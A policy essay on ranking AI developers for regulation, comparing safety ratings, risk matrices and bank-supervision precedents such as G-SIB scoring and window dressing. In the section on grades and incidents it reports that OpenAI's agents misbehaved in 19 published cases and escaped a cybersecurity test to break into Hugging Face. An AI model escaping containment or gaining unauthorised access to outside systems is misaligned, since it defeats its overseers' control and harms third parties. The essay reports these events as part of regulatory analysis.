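Raters of AI developers must make similar choices about what to include, and research on corporate sustainability ratings shows how much such choices matter. Investors use these ratings to judge companies' environmental, social and governance records. In *Aggregate Confusion* (2022), Florian Berg, Julian Kölbel and Roberto Rigobon compared six agencies' ratings and found an average correlation of 0.54, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Correlations between pairs of agencies ranged from 0.38 to 0.71, far lower than those between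 credit rating agencies.

Berg and his co-authors traced the disagreement to three sources. Differences in measurement accounted for 56% of it, as when one agency judges labour practices by staff turnover and another by lawsuits. Differences in scope, as when one agency counts lobbying and another ignores it, accounted for 38%. The other 6% came from differences in how much weight agencies gave each factor. The researchers also found that an agency with a good opinion of a company overall tended to give it better marks in individual categories.

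If weights had been the main problem, investors could have solved it by applying their own. Differences in measurement are harder to resolve, because the agencies judge the same company differently and averaging their ratings does not show which agency was right. The sustainability agencies also had an advantage that AI raters lack, because the law requires companies to publish much of the information the agencies use.

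### How far the two AI ratings agree

Five companies have both a grade in the summer 2026 Index and a score in SaferAI's study of twelve frameworks. The ranks below compare only these five.

| Company | Index score | Rank | SaferAI score | Rank | Difference in rank (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 1 | 34% | 1 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 2 | 33% | 2 | 0 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 3 | 20% | 4 | 1 |
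| Meta | 1.32 | 4 | 21% | 3 | 1 |
| xAI | 0.65 | 5 | 16% | 5 | 0 |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how similar two orders are. It is 1 if they are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. For n companies the formula is:

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

Spearman's rank correlation here is 1 − 6 × 2 ÷ (5 × 24), or 0.9. The agreement is high, but the comparison covers only five companies. Of the 120 possible orderings, five would agree with the Index at least this well, so a random order would have about a 4% chance of doing so.

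The result also depends on which edition of the Index is used. The winter 2025 edition is a fairer match for SaferAI's study, which scored frameworks from 2025, before the July 2026 update. In that edition, xAI was just ahead of Meta, and the correlation with the same SaferAI scores falls to 0.7. A random order would produce a correlation at least that high 12% of the time.

The two ratings share evidence in the Index's Safety Frameworks domain, but this overlap does not produce their agreement. Without that domain, the average of the other five domain grades still puts the five companies in the same order, so the correlation stays at 0.9. The ratings may still share a bias, because both depend on what companies publish, and a company that writes thorough policies probably writes thorough model cards as well. Reviewers who already think well of a company may also mark it generously everywhere,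 as the sustainability agencies did.

Stelling and colleagues attribute the disagreement over Google DeepMind and Meta mainly to scope, because SaferAI looks only at frameworks while other raters also count research and model cards. They point out that Meta's framework commits it more explicitly to working out how its models could cause harm, while Google DeepMind's uses more optional wording. Yet the Future of Life Institute's reviewers, using SaferAI's own indicators, gave Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C- for their frameworks alone. Scope cannot explain why this assessment differs from SaferAI's, so the reviewers must have measured or weighted the same kind of commitments differently, or seen newer versions of the documents.

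AI Lab Watch, which scored a wider range of practices, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, while SaferAI placed the two companies one percentage point apart. The three raters probably agree well enough to support a rough division between stronger and weaker safety practice, but their scores don't reliably show how far apart two neighbouring companies are, which a combined ranking would require.

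### Grades against incidents

Raters can agree and still all be wrong about what causes failures. A more direct test would compare the grades with what has gone wrong. Fortune reported that by mid-October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of its AI agents misbehaving. A simple count of such cases would make OpenAI look like one of the more dangerous developers, although it has the second-highest grade in the Index.

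The incident count is a poor test because it depends on how honestly developers report their incidents. Suppose one developer has 20 incidents in a year and publishes 18, while another has 60 and publishes three. The second has had three times as many incidents, but its published count is one-sixth as high. The Index also rewards disclosure, so publishing incidents can raise both a company's grade and its incident count.

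Some developers also run many more agents than others, so a fair comparison would divide incidents by hours of agent activity. Outsiders do not have that figure for every company.

Most of OpenAI's 19 cases date from May or June, about when the institute stopped collecting evidence, so the grades can hardly have predicted them. The latest Index also counts major incidents in its grades, and an incident that lowered a grade cannot then be used to prove that the grade was accurate.

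OpenAI led the Index's Risk Assessment domain, partly because it ran a broad range of tests and worked with varied outside testers. In July, after the reviewers had gathered their evidence, OpenAI's agents escaped from one of its own cybersecurity tests and broke into Hugging Face. This casts some doubt on the grade, but a company that runs more tests of dangerous abilities also gives its models more chances to escape. One case is not enough to tell whether the grade was wrong or the company was unlucky.

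A regulator could better test whether ratings predict ordinary incidents by requiring every developer to report its total hours of agent use and each time an agent gains unauthorised access to an outside system. It could save the current grades and compare them with a year of reports. With only nine companies, the rank correlation between grades and incident rates would have to reach about 0.6 before chance became an unlikely explanation. A rating that predicted minor break-ins might still fail to predict a catastrophe. CAMELS ratings predict hundreds of ordinary bank failures, but they did not reflect the danger at Silicon Valley Bank.

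### What a rating can do without probabilities

Defenders of safety ratings can point out that CAMELS ratings are not probabilities either. Cole and Gunther stress that regulators designed them to summarise a bank's condition, not to predict failure, and a five-step scale is crude. Yet the tenth of banks with the worst recent ratings included 89% of those that later failed. An AI rating could similarly put developers in roughly the right order, even if nobody knows what yearly chance of disaster a C+ implies.

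This is a fair reply to the demand for probabilities, but it does not show that the AI ratings are good at distinguishing developers that are more likely to fail from those that are less likely to. Researchers know that CAMELS ratings do this well for banks because they compared the ratings with bank failures. Bank examiners also rated each bank's actual losses and capital, whereas the AI ratings mostly cover procedures.

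The defenders' stronger argument is that the ratings can identify missing precautions. Reviewers can see without failure statistics that a company has no published safety framework, or that nothing in its procedures stops a release after a bad test result. The Index's latest edition recommended that OpenAI assess the risks of internal use before a model is widely used within the company, rather than afterwards. The Hugging Face incident, which involved a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, suggests that reviewers were right to focus on internal use. At Silicon Valley Bank, too, the findings on liquidity were correct and specific while the liquidity rating was still a 1.

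The reviewers' comments are therefore more useful to a regulator than the grade. An inspector can check a comment such as "no independent body can stop a release", and the company can fix the problem it describes. Reducing the comment to a few tenths of a point in an average loses most of that usefulness and implies a precision that nobody has tested.

### Quantitative models of AI risk

Some researchers are trying to estimate likelihoods directly. Engineers have long done this for nuclear reactors, where serious accidents are also rare. They break an accident into steps and estimate the chance of each. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), by SaferAI researchers and outside experts, applies a similar approach to AI. It presents nine models of cyberattacks that criminals might carry out with AI's help.

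Each model divides an attack into steps and estimates how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they try, how often they succeed and how much harm they do. Few of these quantities can be observed, so the researchers asked cybersecurity experts to estimate them from AI systems' scores on hacking tests. They also used language models to simulate additional experts. A computer then drew thousands of random values from the estimated ranges and combined them to produce a range of possible damage.

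As an invented example, suppose 200 criminal groups each attempt five attacks a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success does €2 million of damage. That makes 20 successes and €40 million of damage a year. If an AI model raises the number of groups to 240, attempts per group to six and the success rate to 3%, there are about 43 successes and €86 million of damage a year, an increase of about €46 million.

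If each of the four estimates could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, and the errors are independent, the result is typically uncertain by a factor of about four. If the experts are too optimistic about all four, it could be wrong by a factor of sixteen. This is still better than a letter grade, because anyone who disagrees can find the number they dispute and replace it. For common crimes such as fraud and ransomware, researchers can also check the starting figures against police and insurance records.

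These models do not yet provide a likelihood score for developers. They estimate what criminals could do with an AI system of a given ability, so two companies with equally capable systems would get the same result unless someone also measured how often each company's safeguards stop an attack. The damage score would already include capability, so a regulator that multiplied it by this estimate would count capability twice. The method is weakest for an AI system that acts against its developer's intentions. Experts can use the long history of cybercrime to estimate each step of an attack, but for a lasting loss of control over an AI system, they would have to guess the estimates for most steps, and possibly what the steps are.

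## What happens to the ranking when a safety rating is added

Suppose a regulator uses the AI Safety Index anyway, as a rough guide to how likely each developer is to fail. The regulator has to turn the grades into numbers it can combine with a damage score, and the method it chooses can change which developer ranks first.

Suppose two invented developers, A and B, have impact scores of 300 and 100. To keep the grades realistic, A has the highest score in the summer 2026 Index (2.66) and B has the lowest (0.33), but neither represents the real company with that score.

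An A+ is worth 4.3 in the Index, so a simple stand-in for likelihood is how far a developer's grade falls below 4.3. The shortfall is 1.64 for A and 3.97 for B. Multiplying by impact gives A 492 and B 397, so A stays first. If each grade point instead means a tenfold difference in the likelihood of failure, B is about 214 times (10^2.33) as likely to fail as A, because its grade is 2.33 points lower. If A's expected damage is then set at 300, B's is about 21,400, which puts B first.

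| Method | A | B | First |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact alone | 300 | 100 | A |
| Impact × shortfall from an A+ (4.3) | 492 | 397 | A |
| Impact × shortfall from an A- (3.7) | 312 | 337 | B |
| Impact ÷ Index score | 113 | 303 | B |
| Impact × likelihood, tenfold per grade point | 300 | 21,400 | B |
| Impact × a factor from 0.8 (best) to 1.2 (worst) | 240 | 120 | A |

All five methods that use the grades treat a better grade as a sign of safety, but two rank A first and three rank B first. Counting an A- as good enough, instead of an A+, lowers both shortfalls by only 0.6 but reverses the order. The bounded factor in the last row, taken from the FDIC's premium formula, leaves A well ahead.

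The problem remains if the regulator averages the two scores. Suppose it expresses each impact score as a percentage of the highest on the list, and each shortfall as a percentage of 4.3. A gets 100% and 38%, for an average of 69, while B gets 33% and 92%, for an average of 63. Then a much larger developer joins the list with an impact score of 500. A's impact percentage falls to 60% and B's to 20%, so their averages become 49 and 56, and B overtakes A although neither company has changed.

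The ranking can also depend on the weights in the average. In *The Trouble With Risk Matrices*, Wall (2011) describes a US Army scoring system that gives severity a weight of 0.6 and likelihood 0.4 without explanation. With only A and B on the list, those weights put A first by 75 to 57, but swapping them puts B first by 69 to 63.

### Grades give an order, not a ratio

In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, Stevens (1946) distinguished scales by what their numbers mean. An ordinal scale gives only an order. His example is the hardness scale for minerals, where any other rising series of numbers would rank the minerals equally well. An interval scale also has equal steps, but its zero is a convention, so 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C. On a ratio scale, such as weight, zero means none of the quantity, so one value can be twice another.

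Multiplying two scores gives a reliable ranking only if both are on ratio scales, which have a fixed zero point. Switching from kilograms to pounds multiplies every weight by the same number, so the order of the products stays the same. Moving the zero point can change the order, which is why B overtook A when the regulator measured shortfalls from 3.7.

An impact score built from quantities such as users or spending comes close to a ratio scale, although twice the users need not mean twice the damage. Letter grades are ordinal, so a B and a C show which company the reviewer thinks is better but not by how much. Putting numbers on the grades assumes the steps are equal, and even then nobody has shown that an A+ means no chance of failing.

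The shortfall method does assume this. Krisper (2021) points out in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* that when two scores are multiplied, a zero on one makes the result zero, however high the other is. A developer with a perfect 4.3 would have a shortfall of zero and a combined score of zero, so it would rank last even if its failure could kill millions of people.

Stevens was willing to allow arithmetic on ordinal scores because he saw that averaging them often gave useful results. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, object to using his categories to decide which statistics are allowed. They have a point, since a conversion that works is worth using even if it violates the theory of scales. APRA's practice of raising risk scores to the fourth power was one such conversion. Applying the same formula to the shortfalls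 would make B 34 times as likely to fail as A and rank B first. APRA could check its formula against recorded defaults, but no such record exists for the Index.

### When a rating reverses the order

If the regulator ranks by expected damage, B overtakes A only when:

B's likelihood ÷ A's likelihood > A's impact ÷ B's impact

A's impact is three times B's, so B ranks above A only if it is more than three times as likely to fail. Their grades are 2.33 points apart, so this is true if each grade point multiplies the likelihood of failure by more than about 1.6 (1.6^2.33 is roughly 3). The regulator can therefore rank this pair by judging whether the factor is above or below 1.6, without knowing its exact value.

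The rule also implies that the score with the larger ratios between banks has more influence on the combined ranking. The highest impact score on the current G-SIB list is at most about four times the lowest, since JPMorgan Chase is in the bucket that ends at 529 and the cut-off is 130. Among American banks, those that examiners rated 5 were five times as likely to fail within three years as those rated 4. If likelihoods differed that much among G-SIBs, a one-step difference in rating could reverse the order of any two banks on the list, and likelihood of failure would mostly determine the combined ranking. The bounded factor can change the ratio between two scores by a factor of at most 1.5, so with it, impact mostly determines the ranking.

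A government may not want to rank by expected damage, either. Wall argues that scores for likelihood and severity leave out how strongly the decision-maker wants to avoid each outcome. A government might consider a disaster that does three times the damage nine times as bad, perhaps because the country could not recover from it. B would then rank first only if it were more than nine times as likely to fail, so each grade point would have to change the likelihood of failure by a factor of about 2.6.

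### The same problem in risk matrices

Engineers and hospital managers have long combined likelihood and severity in a risk matrix, a table with categories of likelihood on one side and severity on the other. Each cell has a colour or number that shows how urgent the risk is. A regulator that sorted AI developers by impact class and safety grade, then gave each combination a priority, would be using a risk matrix.

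*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) shows mathematically that typical risk matrices can correctly compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than 10%. Such matrices give very different risks the same rating and sometimes rate the smaller risk higher. Krisper repeats Cox's example of two fuel leaks, one that loses an ounce five times an hour and another that loses 10 pounds once a week. An American military standard would rate the second as more serious, even though the first loses 52.5 pounds a week.

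Part of the trouble is that the cells of a matrix have straight edges, while points with the same expected damage lie on a curve when likelihood is plotted against severity. Some cells therefore contain both larger and smaller risks than their neighbours. Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains that only one way of colouring a three-by-three matrix meets Cox's modest requirements, such as that every risk in the top category should exceed every risk in the bottom one. That colouring puts everything with the lowest likelihood in the bottom category, whatever its severity. An AI developer with a good enough safety grade would therefore fall into the least urgent group, no matter how much damage its failure could do.

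Matrices do worst when severe hazards tend to be rare and mild ones common. Cox found that in that case they can be worse than choosing at random. Suppose both scales run from 0 to 1 with a cut at 0.5, and each hazard's severity and frequency add up to 0.75. A hazard with a severity of 0.40 and a frequency of 0.35 is below the cut on both scales, so it gets a low rating. One with a severity of 0.70 and a frequency of 0.05 gets a medium rating, but its expected damage (severity times frequency) is 0.035, a quarter of the first hazard's 0.14.

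AI developers may well follow this pattern. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have the best grades in the Index, and they also make some of the most capable and widely used models. If the grades reflect the likelihood of failure at all, the companies whose failure would do the most damage are among the less likely to fail for a given level of capability and use. Many pairs would then resemble A and B, where one developer's failure would do more damage and the other's is more likely, and their order would depend on the conversion.

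Whether this does much harm in practice is less clear. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, tested Cox's warning on twelve infections that blood transfusions can spread. The deadliest were very rare, and the correlation between frequency and severity was −0.81. In the Canadian records, infections rated medium carried more risk than those rated low, though risks within the low category differed a thousandfold. The researchers got a wrong order only after adding artificial cases that fitted the pattern in the data. They concluded that decisions should draw on a matrix but not rest on it alone. Their result is only mildly reassuring for AI, because they could place most infections in the matrix using measured frequencies.

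*Retrospective on the risk matrix, part II* (2024), a review of the mathematics, found that existing evidence suggests the risk matrix is unreliable. JPT's *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices* summarises a study of 30 oil and gas papers that used matrices. Five gave low numbers to the worst risks and the rest gave them high ones, and this choice could change which risk came first. The regulator faces much the same choice in deciding whether to divide A's and B's impact by their Index scores or multiply it by their shortfalls.

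Taggart and Wilke (2025), in *Warnings based on risk matrices*, repair the matrix for weather warnings by giving each category a definite meaning. In their example for heavy rain in Sydney, "likely" means a probability from 40% up to 70%, and the lowest level of dangerous rain starts above 100 mm in 24 hours. Forecasters state a probability for each level of rain, and the weather service can score those probabilities against the rain that falls. An AI regulator could do the same for minor break-ins by AI agents, which are common enough to count. It could define a catastrophe just as clearly, but it would have no outcomes to score the probabilities against.

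### Pairs that nobody can rank

A regulator could show its uncertainty by giving each likelihood a range. Suppose it thinks each grade point roughly doubles the likelihood of failure, so B is about five times as likely to fail as A. The regulator then adds developer C, which has B's grade but an impact score of only 10. It believes each of its three likelihood estimates could be off by a factor of three in either direction.

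| Developer | Impact | Likelihood relative to A | Expected damage | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 300 | 1 | 300 | 100–900 |
| B | 100 | 5 | 500 | 167–1,500 |
| C | 10 | 5 | 50 | 17–150 |

B has the highest estimate, but its range overlaps with most of A's. *Uncertainty in Ranking* (Rising, 2021) shows how such ranges lead to a partial order, in which only some pairs are ranked. If the regulator ranks only pairs whose ranges don't overlap, the only ranking it can make is B above C.

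The regulator can do a little better by putting a range on the comparison itself. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) ranks two language models only if the range for the difference between them excludes zero. For expected damage, the regulator would rank two developers only if the range for the ratio between them excludes one. If each estimate could be wrong by a factor of three and the errors are independent, the ratio could be wrong by a factor of about 4.7. The factor is less than nine because both errors are unlikely to be extreme in opposite directions. A's estimate is six times C's, so the regulator can now rank A above C, but B's is only 1.7 times A's, so A and B stay unranked relative to each other.

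Rankings are often uncertain even with much better data. *csranks* (2024), which describes software for measuring this uncertainty, uses an international comparison of pupils' mathematics scores as an example. The United Kingdom came 13th, but its true rank could be anywhere from 7th to 23rd. Ranks near the top and bottom were more certain. In *League Tables and Their Limitations*, Goldstein and Spiegelhalter (1996) stressed the need to allow for uncertainty when comparing health and education institutions.

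Asking for a range can also change the estimates. In *Comparing Traditional and Graphical Risk Matrices* (2025), healthcare workers rated the same scenarios with an ordinary matrix and with a graphical one that showed uncertainty. Their ratings differed systematically between the two, especially for probability.

A's lead over B on impact doesn't settle which has the higher expected damage. Leaving likelihood out because of these unranked pairs would hide that uncertainty from anyone who reads the list as a ranking of overall danger.

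### Which decisions need a single order

Ranking the same developers by two scores does not require converting between safety grades and likelihood of failure. The table also includes some of the duties from the earlier sketch of a two-score scheme.

| Developer | Impact class | Index grade | Minimum duties | Response to the grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | High | C+ | Outside tests before release, yearly inspection | None beyond the minimum |
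| B | Medium | F | Published safety framework, inspection every three years | Inspection within three months |
| C | Low | F | Incident reports | Written questions |

The regulator can act on every row without deciding whether A or B is more dangerous overall. It can also rank B above C with confidence, because they have the same grade and B has a higher impact. That order holds under any conversion that treats equal grades equally. The order of two developers depends on how much weight a grade point gets relative to impact only when one has the higher impact and the other has the worse grade, as with A and B.

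A regulator needs a single ranking to decide where to send its only spare inspection team, but not to set minimum duties, order a company to fix a fault or help a hospital choose a supplier. Even for the inspection, it needs to know only which developer comes first. If it thinks that a company with B's grade is probably more than three times as likely to fail as one with A's, and that an inspection would help equally at both, it should send the team to B. If it is wrong, A still has its yearly inspection.

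A fee based on expected damage requires more than a ranking, because the regulator has to decide how much more one developer should pay than another. B would pay 71 times as much as A under the tenfold conversion, but about a fifth less than A if the regulator used the shortfall from 4.3.

### When a developer publishes little

B's low grade could mean that its reviewers found bad practices, or that they had almost no information. The Future of Life Institute reports that xAI did not return the survey in 2026, for the first time since the Index began. xAI's score nearly halved from the previous edition. The reviewers had serious complaints about xAI's conduct, but nobody outside the panel can tell how much of the drop happened because they had less information.

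Suppose B has good procedures that it has never published, and the reviewers would have given it a 2.0 if they had seen them. With a doubling per grade point, B's expected damage would be about 160 instead of 500, and A would come first with 300. B could drop from first place to second by publishing documents it already has, without becoming any safer.

Raters still have a reasonable case for counting silence against a company. A developer with good practices can usually improve its reputation by showing them. If most careful companies publish, those that don't are more likely to have something to hide. Giving silent companies the benefit of the doubt could also leave a company better off hiding a weakness than admitting it. And a company can correct a mistaken low grade far more easily than outsiders can discover what it has kept secret.

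However, this reasoning works only if publishing is easy, safe and believable. A detailed account of how a company guards its model weights could help a thief. A small developer may have nobody to write policies for foreign reviewers, and a developer that answers to a strict national regulator may see no need to write them. Reviewers also can't conclude much from some missing information. For example, the institute's panel found it unclear which body inside Google DeepMind can stop a release independently of the company's executives. The company may have no such body, which would be a real weakness, or it may have one that it could describe in a published paragraph.

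The best way to treat missing information depends on whether the rater can get it. The Future of Life Institute cannot force a company to answer, so it has some reason to give low marks for silence, provided it also shows how much information each grade rests on. A regulator with a legal right to ask for documents has less reason to treat silence as danger. It could record B's grade as a range from 0.33 to 2.0. With a doubling per grade point, B's expected damage is then between about 160 and 500. A's 300 lies inside that range, so the regulator would leave the two unranked and send an inspector to B to find out which end is closer to the truth.

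## What each design rewards, and how it can be gamed

A developer that can improve its place in a ranking by publishing documents it already has will probably publish them. Companies learn how a ranking works and respond to it, so a regulator has to ask what each design would lead them to do.

A ranking by damage alone rewards a company for making its failure less harmful. A bank can shrink or do less business with other banks. Regulators intend the capital surcharge partly as an incentive to do this, according to Pliszka and Schlam's *Do G-SIBs engage in window-dressing behavior*. An AI developer could make it easier for customers to switch to a competitor, leave dangerous knowledge out of its models, or give its AI agents access to fewer outside systems.

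A combined ranking also lets a company improve its place through its safety rating. Suppose a developer has an impact score of 300 and an average rating, and the regulator multiplies impact by a factor between 0.8 for the best rating and 1.2 for the worst. The developer can lower its combined score to 240 by cutting its impact by a fifth, which might mean giving up a fifth of its customers, or by earning the best rating and keeping them all. Most companies would choose the rating. That is good for everyone if the company takes better precautions to earn it, but not if it only improves its documents.

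Splitting a company in two can shrink the risk from a bank, but it would increase the risk of theft from an AI developer. Each new bank has about half the loans and deposits, while each new AI company may keep a full copy of the model, which gives thieves two targets instead of one. A regulator that scored the two AI companies separately by their number of users would still record an improvement.

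### How banks shrink for a day

Ten of the thirteen Basel indicators measure amounts at a single moment, and banks have reported them as of the end of their financial year. The other three, payments, underwriting and trading volume, cover the whole year. A bank can therefore lower most of its score by being smaller on 31 December.

Suppose a bank has a G-SIB score of 236 for most of the year, with a score of 600 on the derivatives indicator. At the end of December it closes a quarter of its derivatives, cutting that indicator to 450. The complexity category averages three indicators, so it falls by 50 points. The G-SIB score falls by 10 to 226, which moves the bank from bucket 2 to bucket 1. If the bank has €900 billion of risk-weighted assets, its surcharge falls from €13.5 billion to €9 billion. It can rebuild the derivatives position in January.

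Window dressing raises the scores of banks that don't do it, because the score measures each bank's share of a total. If window dressing cuts the sample's total derivatives by 5%, a bank that changes nothing sees its derivatives score rise from 600 to about 632. That adds two points to its G-SIB score, which would move a bank at 228 points into bucket 2. SUERF's *Is window dressing by banks systemically important* points out that each bank's window dressing therefore gives the others more reason to do the same.

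*Behind the Scenes of the Beauty Contest* (Behn, Mangiante and colleagues, 2022) found that systemically important banks reduce a range of activities at year-end, which lowers their surcharges. The reductions are larger at banks with more to gain and those whose balance sheets are easier to adjust. *Global banking watchdog cracks down on big lenders gaming capital rules* (Jones, 2024) cites an estimate by the Bank for International Settlements that up to 13 banks in the European Union would have faced closer supervision and higher capital requirements without such window dressing. In the United States, the Federal Reserve cites a study in which G-SIBs cut their derivatives at year-end by more than other banks did.

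Some of the shrinkage has innocent causes. The European Central Bank (ECB, 2023) notes that year-end figures also reflect seasonal changes in demand. FX Markets' *Basel Committee prepares crackdown on bank ‘window dressing’* reports that the Basel Committee's researchers attributed only about half of the year-end contractions they observed to window dressing. Three financial trade associations, GFMA, IIF and ISDA, disputed that the evidence was robust. But seasonal demand does not easily explain why the banks with the most to gain shrink the most.

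### Averages instead of a single day

In March 2024 the Basel Committee called window dressing unacceptable and proposed to replace year-end values with averages over the year. It considered averaging quarter-end, month-end or daily values. The table shows how each choice would affect the bank in the example.

| What counts | Points saved by shrinking only on 31 December | When the bank must be smaller to save all 10 points |
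|---|---|---|
| Year-end value | 10 | One day |
| Average of four quarter-ends | 2.5 | Four days |
| Average of twelve month-ends | 0.8 | Twelve days |
| Average of about 250 working days | 0.04 | All year |

The Basel Committee preferred daily averages because they would remove the incentive for window dressing entirely. A bank that keeps its derivatives low all year really has become less important. Banks would still report once a year, but they would need reliable figures for every day, and some assets are hard to value that often. UK Finance (2024), which represents about 300 firms, opposed such frequent averaging. The Committee considered easier rules for smaller banks and for difficult indicators, but warned that if only some indicators used daily averages, banks might shift their window dressing to the others.

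The Basel Committee adopted its final amendments in October 2026 and opened a broader consultation on the G-SIB method the same day. The Federal Reserve proposed its own version in March. Under it, American G-SIBs would report daily averages for most of the positions they can easily trade away for a day, such as derivatives and securities held for trading. They would use month-end averages for cross-border claims, assets held in custody and assets that are hard to value. The Federal Reserve also hopes to reduce the disruption that can occur in some financial markets when the banks pull back at year-end.

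An AI regulator would face the same problem if it tested each developer's best model every June, because a developer could wait until July to finish its next one. A yearly average would work well for the number of users. The regulator should use the year's highest level for a model's abilities, because a thief who breaks in on a single day can take the most capable model the company has that day.

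### Whether designation changed banks

A lasting change in how banks behave would matter more than a temporary one every December. Jones reports that a Basel Committee study, published alongside the committee's 2024 proposal, found that G-SIBs' role had shrunk in every category of systemic importance over the previous decade. The study concluded that the banks seemed to have adjusted their balance sheets. But a bank's share can fall without the bank getting smaller, and window dressing could account for part of the decline.

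*Does regulation only bite the less profitable?* (Goel, Lewrick and Mathur, 2021) compared G-SIBs with similar banks that the rules did not affect. Only the less profitable G-SIBs reduced their systemic importance relative to these peers. The more profitable ones kept growing as fast as their peers, since they had more to lose by shrinking and could more easily build up the required capital from their earnings.

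The leading AI developers would probably behave like the profitable banks. They expect enormous returns from more capable models, so few would hold back a model to avoid a higher impact class. A ranking by damage alone would therefore do little to slow them, but regulators could still use it to place the strictest duties on the companies whose failure would do the most harm.

*The impact of G-SIB identification on bank lending* (Behn and Schramm, 2021) studied large loans that several banks make together. It found that designation did not reduce the amount G-SIBs lent, but the banks moved towards safer borrowers. This may be partly because the surcharge depends on risk-weighted assets as well as on the score.

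The Financial Stability Board's 2021 evaluation of its reforms for banks considered too big to fail found that large banks had become more resilient and easier to wind up, and that the benefits to society exceeded the costs, although obstacles to winding up a large bank remained. It evaluated the reforms as a package, including extra capital, loss-absorbing debt and wind-up plans, so it cannot show how much the ranking itself contributed. Two years later, the Swiss authorities arranged a state-backed sale of Credit Suisse rather than carry out its wind-up plan.

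### Whether the label promises a rescue

An official list of important banks could worsen moral hazard if creditors take it as a promise of rescue and watch the banks less closely. *The perennial challenge to counter Too-Big-to-Fail in banking* (Moenninghoff, Ongena and Wieandt, 2015) found that news of stricter rules lowered the share prices of the banks they would cover, but that officially naming the banks partly offset the loss. Investors may have taken the label to mean that governments would not let these banks collapse. Yet creditors hardly need a list to guess which banks a government would save. Silicon Valley Bank was not on the official list, and the US government still guaranteed all its deposits. Keeping the list secret would therefore do little to prevent moral hazard, whereas extra capital and debt that authorities can cancel reduce the need for a rescue.

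For AI developers, this worry applies most directly to insolvency. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that the government might guarantee loans for AI chips, but soon withdrew the remark. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, ruled out a federal bailout and argued that other leading developers would take the place of one that failed. This argument from substitutability would become less convincing if hospitals and government departments came to depend on a single developer.

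No rescue could undo the theft of a model or an attack carried out with its help. A developer may still take too much risk with either, because it can't pay for more damage than its assets cover. If a company worth €500 billion causes €2 trillion of damage, others bear at least three-quarters of the loss, whether or not the company is on a list.

A closer counterpart to an implied rescue is a government's reluctance to stop a developer it relies on. If a country's army and tax office use one company's models, ministers may overrule an inspector who wants to halt a release. An official label might strengthen the company's argument that it is too important to interrupt. The company could also advertise a high rank, since investors may take "most dangerous if it fails" to mean "most capable". A regulator could reduce the publicity value by publishing broad impact classes instead of exact ranks.

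### Pledges that companies withdrew

A rating based on AI developers' promises can mislead, and the clearest evidence is their retreat from pledges to pause. The summer 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped commitments to pause on their own if their models approached specified danger levels. Some had made a pause depend on what their competitors did. The reviewers wrote that such changes had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

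Anthropic, OpenAI and the chief executive of Google DeepMind have since expressed support for the option of a coordinated pause. Such a pause would require several companies, including some in the United States and some in China, to stop at the same time on terms everyone could verify. The proposals do not define what would start or end the pause, or who would decide.

The companies have a serious argument for adding conditions. If one developer stops alone, a less careful competitor may take the lead, which could leave the world in more danger. A company that no longer means to keep a promise should also say so openly. But a rater who credited the original pledge did so when models were far from the danger levels and keeping the promise required no sacrifice. The companies changed their promises as their models became more capable and a pause became more likely.

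The change hardly affected their overall scores. The top three scores fell slightly, and Meta's rose. Improvements elsewhere may have offset the weaker pledges, but readers cannot check this without the reviewers' individual grades.

The Future of Life Institute also found that leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI spoke more reassuringly about safety than their companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation justified. It called stated commitments an unreliable guide to what companies do. For example, Meta's written whistleblowing policy scored reasonably well, but the reviewers criticised the company for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against a former employee.

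These criticisms show that the reviewers look beyond the text. The Risk Assessment domain is meant to cover tests that companies have carried out rather than promised, but the evidence for those tests comes largely from the companies.

### If legal duties depended on the grade

A bad grade now causes a company some embarrassment. If a grade below C+ triggered outside tests before every release, it could delay the company's releases by months, and everyone involved would behave differently.

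Companies would put more pressure on the raters if grades decided who must obey a law. OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C by losing 0.03 points. In a domain with three reviewers, one reviewer who raised a C+ to a B would add 0.04 to the overall score, so a company just below a grade boundary would have good reason to try to persuade a single reviewer. It could also challenge the panel in court. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. Mistral already objects that the Index penalises companies for publishing their models' weights, arguing that their customers can add their own safeguards.

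Credit ratings are a discouraging precedent. Before 2008, banks paid agencies to rate the mortgage securities they created, and could choose the most generous agency. Many investors and regulators relied on these ratings, and securities with the highest grade later collapsed. In 2010 Congress told American regulators to remove references to credit ratings from their rules. If a government accepted either the Index or SaferAI's rating, AI developers could choose between raters too.

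Companies might also disclose less. OpenAI has published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, and few companies would volunteer such cases if each one could bring new legal duties. A grade that rewarded openness could offset some of this, but only if publishing an incident raised the grade more than the incident itself lowered it.

Companies could raise their scores by improving their safety frameworks only on paper. SaferAI gave Anthropic 0% for lacking a management risk committee. If a company with that 0% announced a committee and got 75% instead, its governance score would rise by almost 5 points and its overall score by more than 1, even if the committee never met. A company with the median score in SaferAI's study could triple its score by copying sentences its competitors had published. Secret criteria would make this harder, but would also prevent honest companies from learning what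 to improve.

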